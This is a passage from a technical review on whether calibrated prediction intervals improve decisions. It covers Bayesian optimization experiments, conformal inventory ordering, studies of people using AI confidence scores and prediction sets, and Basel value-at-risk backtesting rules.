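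Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model correctly predicts the average reward of a plan. That doesn't guarantee a better plan, because a calibrated model can give the same forecast for every action. They acknowledge that uncalibrated forecasts can also work well if they rank the actions correctly. Recalibration changes a planner's choice only when it changes that ranking.

### Choosing the next experiment

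Researchers disagree most about Bayesian optimization, a method of finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. An engineer might use it to tune a neural network that takes hours to train. A model fitted to the trials so far predicts the result of every untried setting, with a standard deviation for each prediction. A rule then picks the next setting to try, balancing settings with good predicted results against settings with uncertain predictions. The model is then updated with the new result, and the process repeats.

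A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement. If b is the lowest error found so far, and the model predicts an error of μ with standard deviation σ, then

expected improvement = (b − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (b − μ) ÷ σ

Here Φ and φ are again the area under the standard bell curve and its height. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. The model predicts 9.5% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 11% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 0.76 for B, so the engineer tries B. If an overconfident model halved both standard deviations, the values would be 0.50 and 0.23, and the engineer would try A. Overconfidence can therefore keep a search close to settings already tried.

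Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested whether better calibration improves the search. They ran 1,000 searches for each of four kinds of model, using test functions with one to ten inputs, ten functions for each number of inputs, and ten random starts for each function. Every search began with ten random trials, followed by 90 chosen using the model's expected improvement.

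They then repeated the searches with recalibrated models. Regret here is the distance between the best result found and the true minimum, in standardized units:

| Model | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated | Final regret, raw | Final regret, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Group of neural networks | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
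| Random forest | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.0316 | 0.0396 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.5614 | 0.5858 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of every model, by 29% to 64%, but it didn't reliably reduce regret. All four changes in final regret are small enough that they could be due to chance. The Gaussian process's total regret over the whole search rose by 31%, from 6.8 to 8.9, about two standard errors if the runs were independent.

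Foldager and colleagues also examined whether models that were better calibrated before any recalibration searched better. Across all these models, calibration error and final regret had a correlation of 0.28, so worse calibration went with worse results. But within three of the four kinds of model, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.07. Within the Bayesian neural networks it was −0.23, so the worse-calibrated ones did slightly better. These networks probably account for much of the overall correlation, because they were by far the worst calibrated and their final regret of 0.56 was higher than the 0.30 from choosing settings at random. Someone who compared only the four kinds of model could easily have attributed differences in regret to calibration when they had other causes.

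Miscalibration did matter when it was severe enough. In another experiment, Foldager and colleagues multiplied the models' standard deviations by factors from 0.01 to 100. Small changes did little harm, but regret rose quickly once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. The Gaussian process started with an error of 0.017, so recalibration could do little to improve it. At the same calibration error, overconfident models also did better than underconfident ones. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions leave room for improvement everywhere, so the search becomes almost random.

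### Smaller tests that found gains

*Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. Deshpande and Kuleshov also kept the same model, a Gaussian process, and changed only its calibration. Because a search has no spare data for a calibration set, they left out each past trial in turn, refitted the model to the others and compared its forecast for the omitted trial with the actual result.

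Their simplest example is the Forrester function, a curve with a shallow dip near 0.2 and a much deeper one between 0.6 and 0.9. Three starting trials missed the deeper dip. The raw model's intervals were so narrow that the search never tried that region and stayed at the shallow dip. Recalibration widened the intervals, so the search explored the region and found the minimum.

The average results on three functions, where lower is better, were:

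| Function | Raw | Recalibrated | Runs in which recalibration did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester (1 input) | −0.99 | −4.98 | 4 of 5 |
| Ackley (2 inputs) | 12.36 | 6.00 | 4 of 5 |
| Alpine (10 inputs) | 15.51 | 12.54 | 3 of 5 |

These are large average gains from very few runs. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least four runs out of five about 19% of the time. On seven further functions, Deshpande and Kuleshov count four improvements, two similar results and one worse result. They also tuned image-recognition networks. On one set of images, tuning with recalibration reached a lower error in about half as many steps, but on another, recalibration didn't help.

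Deshpande and colleagues later applied their online recalibration method, described earlier, to the same kind of search. They again started with three trials and averaged five runs with the same model:

| Function | Raw | Recalibrated | Improvement, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley (2 inputs) | 9.93 | 8.31 | 0.3 |
| Six-hump camel (2 inputs) | −0.38 | −1.03 | 4.5 |
| Ackley (10 inputs) | 14.64 | 10.87 | 1.6 |
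| Alpine (10 inputs) | 13.91 | 12.16 | 0.7 |

The average improved on all four functions, but only the improvement on the six-hump camel function is clearly larger than chance. All five runs also started from the same trials, so they don't show how the method would do from other starting points.

### Why do the results differ?

The number of starting trials may explain part of the disagreement. Deshpande and Kuleshov varied it on the Forrester function and measured the area under a curve of the best result so far, which is smaller when a search makes faster progress:

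| Starting trials | Runs in which recalibration did better | Change in area |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 5 | −19% |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | −9% |
| 7 | 2 of 5 | −2% |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | +1% |

Foldager and colleagues started every search with ten trials, and Deshpande and Kuleshov found no benefit from recalibration with that many either. Ten trials already cover most of a simple curve, whereas with only three a model can easily give narrow intervals in a region where it has no data. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ten trials are still very few for a function with ten inputs.

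Another explanation, from Foldager and colleagues, is that a search provides too little data to recalibrate well. Even if the model is perfect, the share of results below its predicted median has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over ten independent trials. Recalibration could therefore make a good model worse, as it did when they tuned networks that recognize handwritten digits. It raised the Gaussian process's calibration error on separate test data from 0.019 to 0.041.

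But Deshpande and Kuleshov found the largest gains with three starting trials, where recalibration should do worst if small samples were the only problem. A likely reason is that recalibration widened the intervals, which made the search explore more whether or not the new widths were accurate.

If so, an engineer might get the same benefit without recalibrating. Deshpande and colleagues' online test used a rule that picks the setting with the lowest value of μ − kσ, where k controls how much the search explores. Doubling every standard deviation σ has the same effect as doubling k. Foldager and colleagues suggest that adjusting the amount of exploration directly may work better than recalibration. Comparing a recalibrated model with a raw one that uses a well-chosen k would help settle this.

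Average calibration may also be the wrong measure. Foldager and colleagues measured it on random settings, but a search spends most of its trials near the best setting found so far. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) warns that a model can become overconfident in that region, where its predictions drive the next choice. A model could look well calibrated overall and still misdirect the search, like the wind farm's intervals described earlier.

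Newer work gives little reason to expect large gains from calibration alone. In *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), adding a calibration step to a model that combines several smaller ones reduced average regret by 1.4%. In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on nine tasks, including searches for new materials, with 20 runs each. They found that calibration didn't predict how well a model searched, but the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

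Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the decision rule. In a search for porous materials, one neural network's final regret was 0.88 when the program tried the material with the best predicted value. When the program also used the network's uncertainty to explore, regret rose to 6.13. A Gaussian process did badly either way, with a regret of 6.60 when the program used its uncertainty and 6.71 when it didn't, apparently because the process ranked the materials poorly. Correcting the width of its intervals wouldn't have fixed that ranking, and a program that chooses by predicted value alone doesn't use the widths.

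For an engineer, the evidence favors choosing an accurate model before considering its calibration. Recalibration is most likely to help when a search starts with very few trials and the model is badly overconfident.

### Guaranteeing the result of an order

Some newer methods correct the decision directly. Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2024), in *Certified Inventory Control of Critical Resources*, developed a way of ordering stock that guarantees a chosen service level, meaning the share of periods that end with stock left. It counts stockouts and orders more as the count approaches a limit. The limit grows over time:

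limit in period t = 2 + (αT − 2) × t ÷ T

Here T is the total number of periods and α is the permitted share of stockouts. If there have been E stockouts so far, the shop orders enough to bring its stock up to forecast demand plus an extra amount:

extra stock = tan(90° × (E + 1) ÷ limit)

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants to have stock left on 95% of 300 days, so it can accept 15 stockouts. On day 150 the limit is 8.5 stockouts so far. If the pharmacy has had two, it adds 0.6 units; if six, it adds 3.5; and if seven, it adds 10.8. If it has had eight, a ninth would break the limit, so it stocks enough for the highest possible demand and can't run out. This keeps the total from ever exceeding 15.

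The guarantee holds however demand changes and however poor the forecast is, but only if the pharmacy knows the highest possible demand and orders arrive before the next period's demand. With a lead time of several weeks, the emergency order could arrive too late. The guarantee also covers only the total number of stockouts, so several could still occur close together.

In Hult and colleagues' tests with a 95% target, the method reached about 96% to 99% on three kinds of artificial demand and 99.8% on electricity data. The electricity test covered 4,032 half-hour periods, so the target allowed 201 stockouts, but there were about eight. A shop with this result would probably be paying for much more stock than it needed to meet its target. The tests didn't compare the method with an ordinary ordering rule, so they confirm the guarantee but don't show how much it improves decisions.

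Cao (2024), in *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification*, corrected the order quantity itself. Suppose a shop wants to meet all demand on 75% of days. Its model predicts the 75% quantile, and the shop has demand records from 19 past days that were not used to train the model. It subtracts the predicted quantile from actual demand on each day, sorts the 19 differences and takes the 15th smallest. If that difference is 6, the shop adds 6 units to every order. By the same rank argument as before, the next day's demand has a 15 in 20 chance of being no higher than the corrected order.

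This version corrects every order by the same amount. Cao's preferred version uses only past days that resemble the new one, such as days with similar weather. That can correct a model that orders too much on cold days and too little on hot days, but it leaves fewer days to learn from.

Cao tested the method on simulated data and on hourly bike rentals in Washington, DC, with four forecasting methods. Cao reports cost reductions of up to 47.3% on the bike data in the paper's abstract, but up to 25% in another version of the abstract. Both figures are best cases, so a typical user should expect less.

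The largest savings probably came from correcting orders that were consistently too high or too low under certain conditions, since better interval widths probably can't explain savings of that size. The bike tests used the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and at those levels even the badly understated standard deviation in the earlier newsvendor example raises costs by at most 4%. The correction left the underlying forecasting method unchanged but removed some errors that a better model would have avoided.

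### Training the forecast for the decision

In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) kept the confidence level fixed and changed how they trained the model. In one application, a battery operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The operator needs a set of possible price patterns that contains the real one with, say, 90% probability, and then chooses the schedule with the best worst-case result in that set.

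Prediction sets with the same coverage can lead to different schedules. Suppose a battery operator expects a megawatt-hour to cost about $20 at night and $50 in the evening, and each price could be $10 higher or lower. If the set includes every combination of prices, the worst case is buying at $30 and selling at $40, for a gain of $10. If running the battery costs $15, the operator won't trade. But if the two prices usually rise and fall together, another set with the same coverage might include only combinations in which the evening price is at least $25 above the night price. The operator would then trade, and would earn at least $10 after costs whenever the real prices fell inside the set.

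The usual approach first trains a model to forecast prices accurately and then calibrates its prediction sets. Yeh and colleagues instead trained the model to reduce the losses from the final decisions, with the conformal correction included in the training. In one version, they had to add a penalty to keep this correction small, because without it the correction grew dramatically during training and the decisions were poor.

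The new method consistently did better than the usual approach on both the battery and investment tasks. Both used conformal calibration and had similar coverage, so the gains came from the different training rather than from a smaller coverage gap. Coverage still fell when conditions changed between calibration and testing, so a battery operator would have to keep checking coverage as the market changed.

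## Do people decide better when they are given prediction intervals?

People can ignore an interval, misread it or overrule the model, whereas a planning program follows its rule every time. Studies often mix three questions: whether an interval helps more than a single forecast, whether a calibrated interval helps more than a miscalibrated one, and whether people notice miscalibration when they see the outcomes. The evidence that intervals help is weak. There is better evidence that calibration matters when people take an AI's advice, and that they can learn to correct for miscalibration when feedback is quick and clear.

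### Choosing how much to produce

In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, Goodwin, Onkal and Thomson (2010) asked people to set the next week's production for a series of products. A shortage cost either twice as much per unit as a surplus or half as much. Participants saw a single forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval.

The intervals did not improve the decisions. The proper response to the unequal costs was to produce more when shortages were expensive and less when surpluses were, and the intervals made participants less likely to do this.

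One possible reason is that neither interval shows the number the planner needs. If a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the best amount to produce is the 67% quantile of demand. If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that amount is 108.6. The 95% interval runs from 61 to 139, and the planner has to guess which point in it to choose. Producing 139 would raise the expected cost by 82% above the minimum, while ignoring the interval and producing 100 would raise it by only 10%.

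Goodwin and colleagues suggested a simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, and found that applying it to 85% intervals would have led to nearly optimal decisions. To see why the level matters, consider a rule that divides the interval in proportion to the costs. When shortages cost twice as much, the planner goes two-thirds of the way from the lower end to the upper end:

| Interval | Lower and upper ends | Where the best order lies | Order under the two-thirds rule | Cost above the minimum |
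|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5 to 113.5 | 82% of the way up | 104.5 | 2.2% |
| 85% | 71.2 to 128.8 | 65% of the way up | 109.6 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60.8 to 139.2 | 61% of the way up | 113.1 | 2.4% |

The rule assumes that demand always falls inside the interval and is spread evenly across it. Orders are therefore too small with a 50% interval, because half of all outcomes fall outside it, and too large with a 95% interval, because demand is concentrated near the middle. At 85% the two errors nearly cancel.

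They don't cancel at every cost ratio, though. If a shortage cost 19 times as much as a surplus, the planner would go 95% of the way up the 85% interval and meet all demand 90% of the time instead of 95%. A company that knows its costs could avoid the problem by showing planners the right quantile directly.

The mild cost ratio also limits what we can learn about calibration from the experiment. If the forecast's standard deviation were 12 instead of 20, applying the two-thirds rule to its 85% interval would cost only 1% more than the minimum. Intervals might help more in a hospital, where a shortage of beds does far more harm than a surplus and the best decision is close to the upper end of the interval.

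### Best-case and worst-case stories

Some planners use scenarios instead of intervals. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students 20 weeks of demand data for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that actual demand would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how to divide a capacity of 750 units among the products. Two of the three groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product.

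The stories made the production decisions worse. Demand varied randomly around 125 units for every product, and students without stories missed this average by 16.9 units. Those who read mild stories missed it by 24.3 and those who read strong ones by 23.4, while a commercial forecasting program missed it by 10.7. The researchers suggest that students focused on the story that agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. After an unusually good week, for example, the optimistic story would have made a chance rise look lasting.

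The students were also far too confident. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the more variable ones, so a forecast of 125 had a 38% and a 20% chance, respectively, of being within 5% of demand. Without stories, the students' answers implied a chance of roughly 75% to 80% for both kinds of product, or a standard deviation of about 5 units. Across all three groups, 402 of the 408 implied standard deviations were too low, and the stories made no significant difference. The program's 95% intervals implied standard deviations of about 13 and 28, which were slightly too large. People may struggle to use a model's intervals, but their own estimates of uncertainty can be much less accurate than the model's.

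### Labeling images with a prediction set

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 600 people. Each person labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels and earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Four of the images resembled the model's training data. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, frost or snow, which made them unfamiliar to the model.

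One group worked without AI help. The others saw the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set built to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The set listed labels from most to least likely but gave no probabilities. Everyone could search for a label that the model hadn't suggested.

The results depended heavily on the kind of image:

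| Images | Average labels in the set | Correct with top guess | Correct with top ten | Correct with prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets were most useful when the model's top guess was likely to be wrong. On the easy unfamiliar images, the top guess was always right, and the extra labels gave people more chances to choose wrongly. Longer sets also seemed to lower accuracy on hard familiar images, where it fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 51.

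On the hard unfamiliar images, people without AI help were right 23.6% of the time in the group with smaller sets and 52.2% in the group with larger ones. In both groups, people without help did better than people who saw only the AI's top guess. In the group with larger sets, they also did about as well as people who saw the set, so reading through 91 labels brought no benefit.

The prediction sets contained the right label for 90% of the hard, unfamiliar images, but people chose it only about half the time.

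Across all the images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top guess, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any suggestions from the model. These averages also depend on the mix of images, three-quarters of which were unfamiliar. Hullman and colleagues put the advantage of sets on unfamiliar images at only 4 percentage points.

Even that advantage may not come from calibration. The top-ten list contained the correct label for only 60% of the hard unfamiliar images with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger ones, so a longer list with no stated coverage might have helped just as much. The conformal guarantee also didn't apply to the distorted images, because they were not exchangeable with the calibration images. The sets' coverage on distorted images happened to stay high in this sample, but was around 80% in others that the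 researchers tried.

Participants couldn't easily tell which display was the most useful. They said they would pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to use their display again, with little difference between displays, although the displays had raised their earnings by only about $0.86 to $0.98. A company that asked its users to choose a display would learn little about which one improved their work.

### What do people do with a set?

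Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a prediction set. Some people use the set to check an answer they already have in mind. Others use it to limit the answers they consider, and some of them may treat everything in the set as equally likely. A cautious person may follow the worst-case rule described earlier. People may also consider answers similar to those in the set, such as other dog breeds when the set contains a terrier.

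These strategies can lead to different actions from the same set. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C, and a 95% set for a new patient contains B and C. The doctor can give one of two treatments:

| Treatment | Score if the patient has A | Score if B | Score if C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 10 |

A doctor who combines the set with these general frequencies would give A a 5% chance and divide the other 95% between B and C in their usual ratio of two to one. The first treatment then has a higher expected score than the second, 6.3 compared with 5.7. A doctor who considers B and C equally likely would choose the second treatment, with an expected score of 7 compared with 5. A doctor who follows the worst-case rule would also choose the second, because its lowest score within the set is 4, while the first treatment's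 is 0.

The first doctor wrongly applies the average coverage of 95% to this particular set. Patients who receive the set {B, C} might have A much more or less often than 5% of the time.

### When a person overrules the model

Organizations often keep people in charge because those people may have information that isn't available to the model. Hullman and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities may then be wrong given what the person knows, even if they are perfectly calibrated on the information available to the model.

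For example, suppose a restaurant's 90% intervals for the number of diners are calibrated, but the model's inputs don't include coach bookings. Coach parties come on 5% of days, and on those days the intervals cover only 20% of outcomes. To average 90%, the intervals must cover 93.7% of outcomes on the other days. A manager who has seen the bookings knows which kind of day it is, so the 90% figure is wrong for that manager every day. Overruling the model on coach days would be sensible.

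A model's coverage guarantee applies only to the intervals it produces, so coverage can change when people replace some of them. Suppose a planner replaces 200 of 1,000 calibrated 90% intervals. If the planner picks the 200 at random and the replacements cover 70% of outcomes, overall coverage falls to (720 + 140) ÷ 1,000 = 86%. If the 200 include 60 of the 100 intervals that would have missed, and the replacements cover 90%, overall coverage rises to (760 + 180) ÷ 1,000 = 94%. A company can't tell from the model's calibration record whether its planner raises or lowers coverage, so it has to record the final intervals and check those too.

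A company could instead forbid people to choose anything outside the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labeled images more accurately under this restriction than when they could choose freely among 16 labels. But the restriction prevents an expert from correcting the model when the right answer is missing from the set. It makes most sense when users have little information of their own, and Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should give the best decisions on average in that case.

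### Does calibration help the person?

To isolate the effect of calibration, an experiment has to keep the model's answers equally accurate and change only its stated uncertainty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with confidence scores instead of intervals. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three choices. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group:

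| AI's average stated confidence | Rate at which people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 |

An error of 10 percentage points in the stated confidence removed about 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice. People too often followed bad advice from the overconfident AI and rejected good advice from the underconfident one. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that its stated confidence was wrong.

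This is good evidence that calibration can affect human decisions, but it may not carry over directly to intervals. The participants had to choose between their own answer and the AI's, and the confidence score was relevant to that choice. In the production experiment, people had to work out a quantity from a range, which they could do badly even if the interval was calibrated.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback after every practice question. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they trusted its answers less and rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve significantly. A warning that an AI overstates its confidence can lead people to underrate its accuracy. Correcting the confidence scores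 before anyone sees them avoids that risk.

### Can people learn to correct the model themselves?

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people could learn from experience how to interpret an AI's confidence. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

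| AI's confidence scores | Correct in rounds 1–10 | Correct in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to believe it only when its stated confidence was above 75%. After 50 rounds, participants did as well with this AI as with the standard one. Participants had more trouble when the confidence scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

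These participants may have done better than those in the photo experiment because they had no opinion of their own to rely on. Learning to use the scores was also unusually easy, because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time.

Users of prediction intervals learn much more slowly, because a coverage gap takes many outcomes to detect. Suppose a shop checks one 90% interval a week and investigates if it counts at least nine misses in 50 weeks. If misses are independent, the shop has a 31% chance of not investigating when true coverage is only 80%, and a 6% chance of investigating when the intervals are calibrated.

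People may also judge each forecast by whether the outcome fell inside the interval, even if the boundary is arbitrary. *The Boundary Effect: Perceived Post Hoc Accuracy of Prediction Intervals* (2018) reports this effect even when the narrow interval is defined as containing 50% of possible outcomes and the wide one 90%. In the production example, demand of 115 would fall outside the 50% interval but inside the 90% interval from the same forecast. Someone who counted every outcome outside the 50% interval as a mistake would judge a perfectly calibrated forecaster wrong in about half of all weeks. Wording can reduce the effect. When the forecast described the upper limit as a value that "can" occur, people regarded outcomes on both sides of it as consistent with the forecast.

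## What happens when a rule ties action to measured coverage?

A regulator can set a rule in advance for responding to forecasts that miss too often. Bank supervisors do this with banks' forecasts of their own trading losses. If a bank has too many misses, its supervisor raises its capital requirement, the amount of its own funds it must keep to absorb losses. The CDC had a similar problem with forecasts of COVID-19 cases but no fixed formula for responding, and it eventually stopped publishing the forecasts.

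### The Basel rule

Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model forecasts its value at risk for the next trading day, a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. This forecast is the upper end of a one-sided 99% interval for the loss. Supervisors call a day with a larger loss an exception, and they call comparing forecasts with results backtesting.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for national supervisors to apply, set out its backtesting rules in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023. A bank counts its exceptions over the latest 12 months, or about 250 trading days, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. A day with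 missing data also counts as an exception.

The count determines a multiplier for the capital requirement that the bank calculates with its models. The table also gives the chance of each count, which the Committee worked out in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Multiplier needed under a bell curve | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
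|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 1.99 (for 10) | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The Committee wanted the higher multipliers to bring a bank's capital back to a 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to about 1.70. This is the single-factor correction described earlier, except that the supervisor applies it to the capital rather than to the forecast. The correction never lowers capital, even for a bank with no exceptions.

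The Committee says that concern about "fat tails" (extreme losses more frequent than a bell curve implies) was important in its choice of multiplier increases. But the current multipliers almost exactly match those a bell curve implies. If losses followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, a bank with five exceptions would need a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.70.

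In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use its model. Each trading desk also has its own test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital with a standard formula. A desk with an accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions at the 99% level and about 6 at the 97.5% level, so only a severe failure forces it to use the formula.

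### What can 250 days show?

An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but five or more in 10.8% of years. Because of the same sampling error, a model with 98% coverage stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time, and one with 97% coverage stays there 12.8% of the time.

No single cutoff avoids both kinds of mistake, which is why the Basel Committee chose three zones. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a cutoff of 15 exceptions would reject an accurate model about 8% of the time and wrongly accept one with 98% coverage about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, and by then the bank might have replaced the model.

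Statisticians often use a test that Kupiec published in 1995. It compares how well the observed exception rate and the promised rate explain the count. With x exceptions in n days and a promised rate of p, the test statistic is

2 × [x × ln(x ÷ np) + (n − x) × ln((n − x) ÷ (n − np))]

The test rejects the stated exception rate at the usual 5% significance level when its statistic exceeds 3.84. For 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, six exceptions give a statistic of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects a model with seven or more. It would reject a model whose true coverage is 98% only about 24% of the time. Unlike the Basel zones, the test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions, since zero exceptions give 5.0.

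Kupiec's test ignores when the exceptions happen. Christoffersen's test, from 1998, checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all on consecutive days. Kupiec's statistic is 0.8, and the bank is in the green zone. But three of the four exceptions were followed by another exception, compared with one of the 245 other days. Christoffersen's statistic for independence is 23.5, well above 3.84. If the four exceptions had been weeks apart, the statistic would have been 0.1.

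Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the count and the clustering. But the usual version of Christoffersen's test only checks for dependence between consecutive days, so it can miss clustering when exceptions fall every few days during a bad month.

### Too cautious, then wrong for weeks

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily value-at-risk forecasts of six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. On average, the banks' losses exceeded these forecasts on less than 0.5% of days, about half the stated rate of 1%. At four of the banks, the average value at risk was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

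The exceptions were large and close together. Almost all fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. At two banks, the average exception exceeded the value at risk by more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results. The Basel multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions, so it is the same whether a loss exceeds the forecast by 1% or 200%.

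Berkowitz and O'Brien then built a much simpler forecast by fitting a GARCH model to each bank's past profits and losses. Such a model raises its estimate of tomorrow's volatility after large surprises and lowers it in calm periods. It used no information about what the bank currently owned. Even so, its exception rate averaged about 1%, and its largest misses were similar to the banks' own, although its value at risk was generally lower. The banks were therefore holding extra capital on ordinary days without getting better protection on the worst days.

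*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern at five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average value at risk was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. After that date, every bank had significantly too many exceptions, and they came in clusters.

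Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that were not significantly different from 1%. Someone who checked only the long-run count would have passed those four, even though nearly all of their exceptions came during the crisis.

The main reason was that the forecasts adjusted slowly. Most of the banks estimated their risk by applying past market movements to their current positions. The banks used one to five years of history, about three on average, so a few turbulent weeks had little weight. A GARCH model again did better, with fewer exceptions and no clustering, but it still had too many during the crisis and overreacted to single large losses. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), a later version of the study, found that the banks' forecasts became too cautious again after the crisis.

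In the third quarter of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would average fewer than one a quarter. Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* reported that exceptions rose sharply at the world's leading banks in 2008.

A count of exceptions can't give much warning of such a change. If a shock raised the daily chance of an exception from 1% to 10%, a bank would need about 50 trading days on average to record five exceptions and 100 to record ten. By then it would have taken the losses. The trade article *Exceptions to the rule* concluded from the crisis that exceptions can't predict which banks will fail or get into difficulty.

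The adaptive conformal method described earlier widens the next interval after every miss. The Basel multiplier raises a bank's capital requirement once it has five misses in a year, but the bank can keep using the same slow forecast.

### Does the rule encourage banks to misstate their risk?

A bank might understate its risk to reduce its capital requirement. Suppose its daily results follow a bell curve centered on zero and its capital requirement is proportional to its value at risk. If the bank understates its value at risk by 12%, coverage falls to 98%, and its multiplier averages 1.66, compared with 1.53 for an accurate bank. The higher multiplier offsets about two-thirds of the saving, so the bank's capital requirement is still about 4% lower on average.

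The average saving is small, but the timing can make understatement more attractive because the saving is immediate, while the penalty comes later, if at all. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* points out that the delay may also let a bank raise new capital when market conditions are better. A bank short of capital today could find that worth the risk of a higher multiplier next year.

The rule can also reward a bank for overstating its risk. If an accurate bank adds 10% to its value at risk, its chance of reaching the amber zone in a given year falls from 10.8% to about 1%. This raises its capital requirement by about 8% on average, but a bank might accept that to avoid a supervisor's questions or losing permission to use its model.

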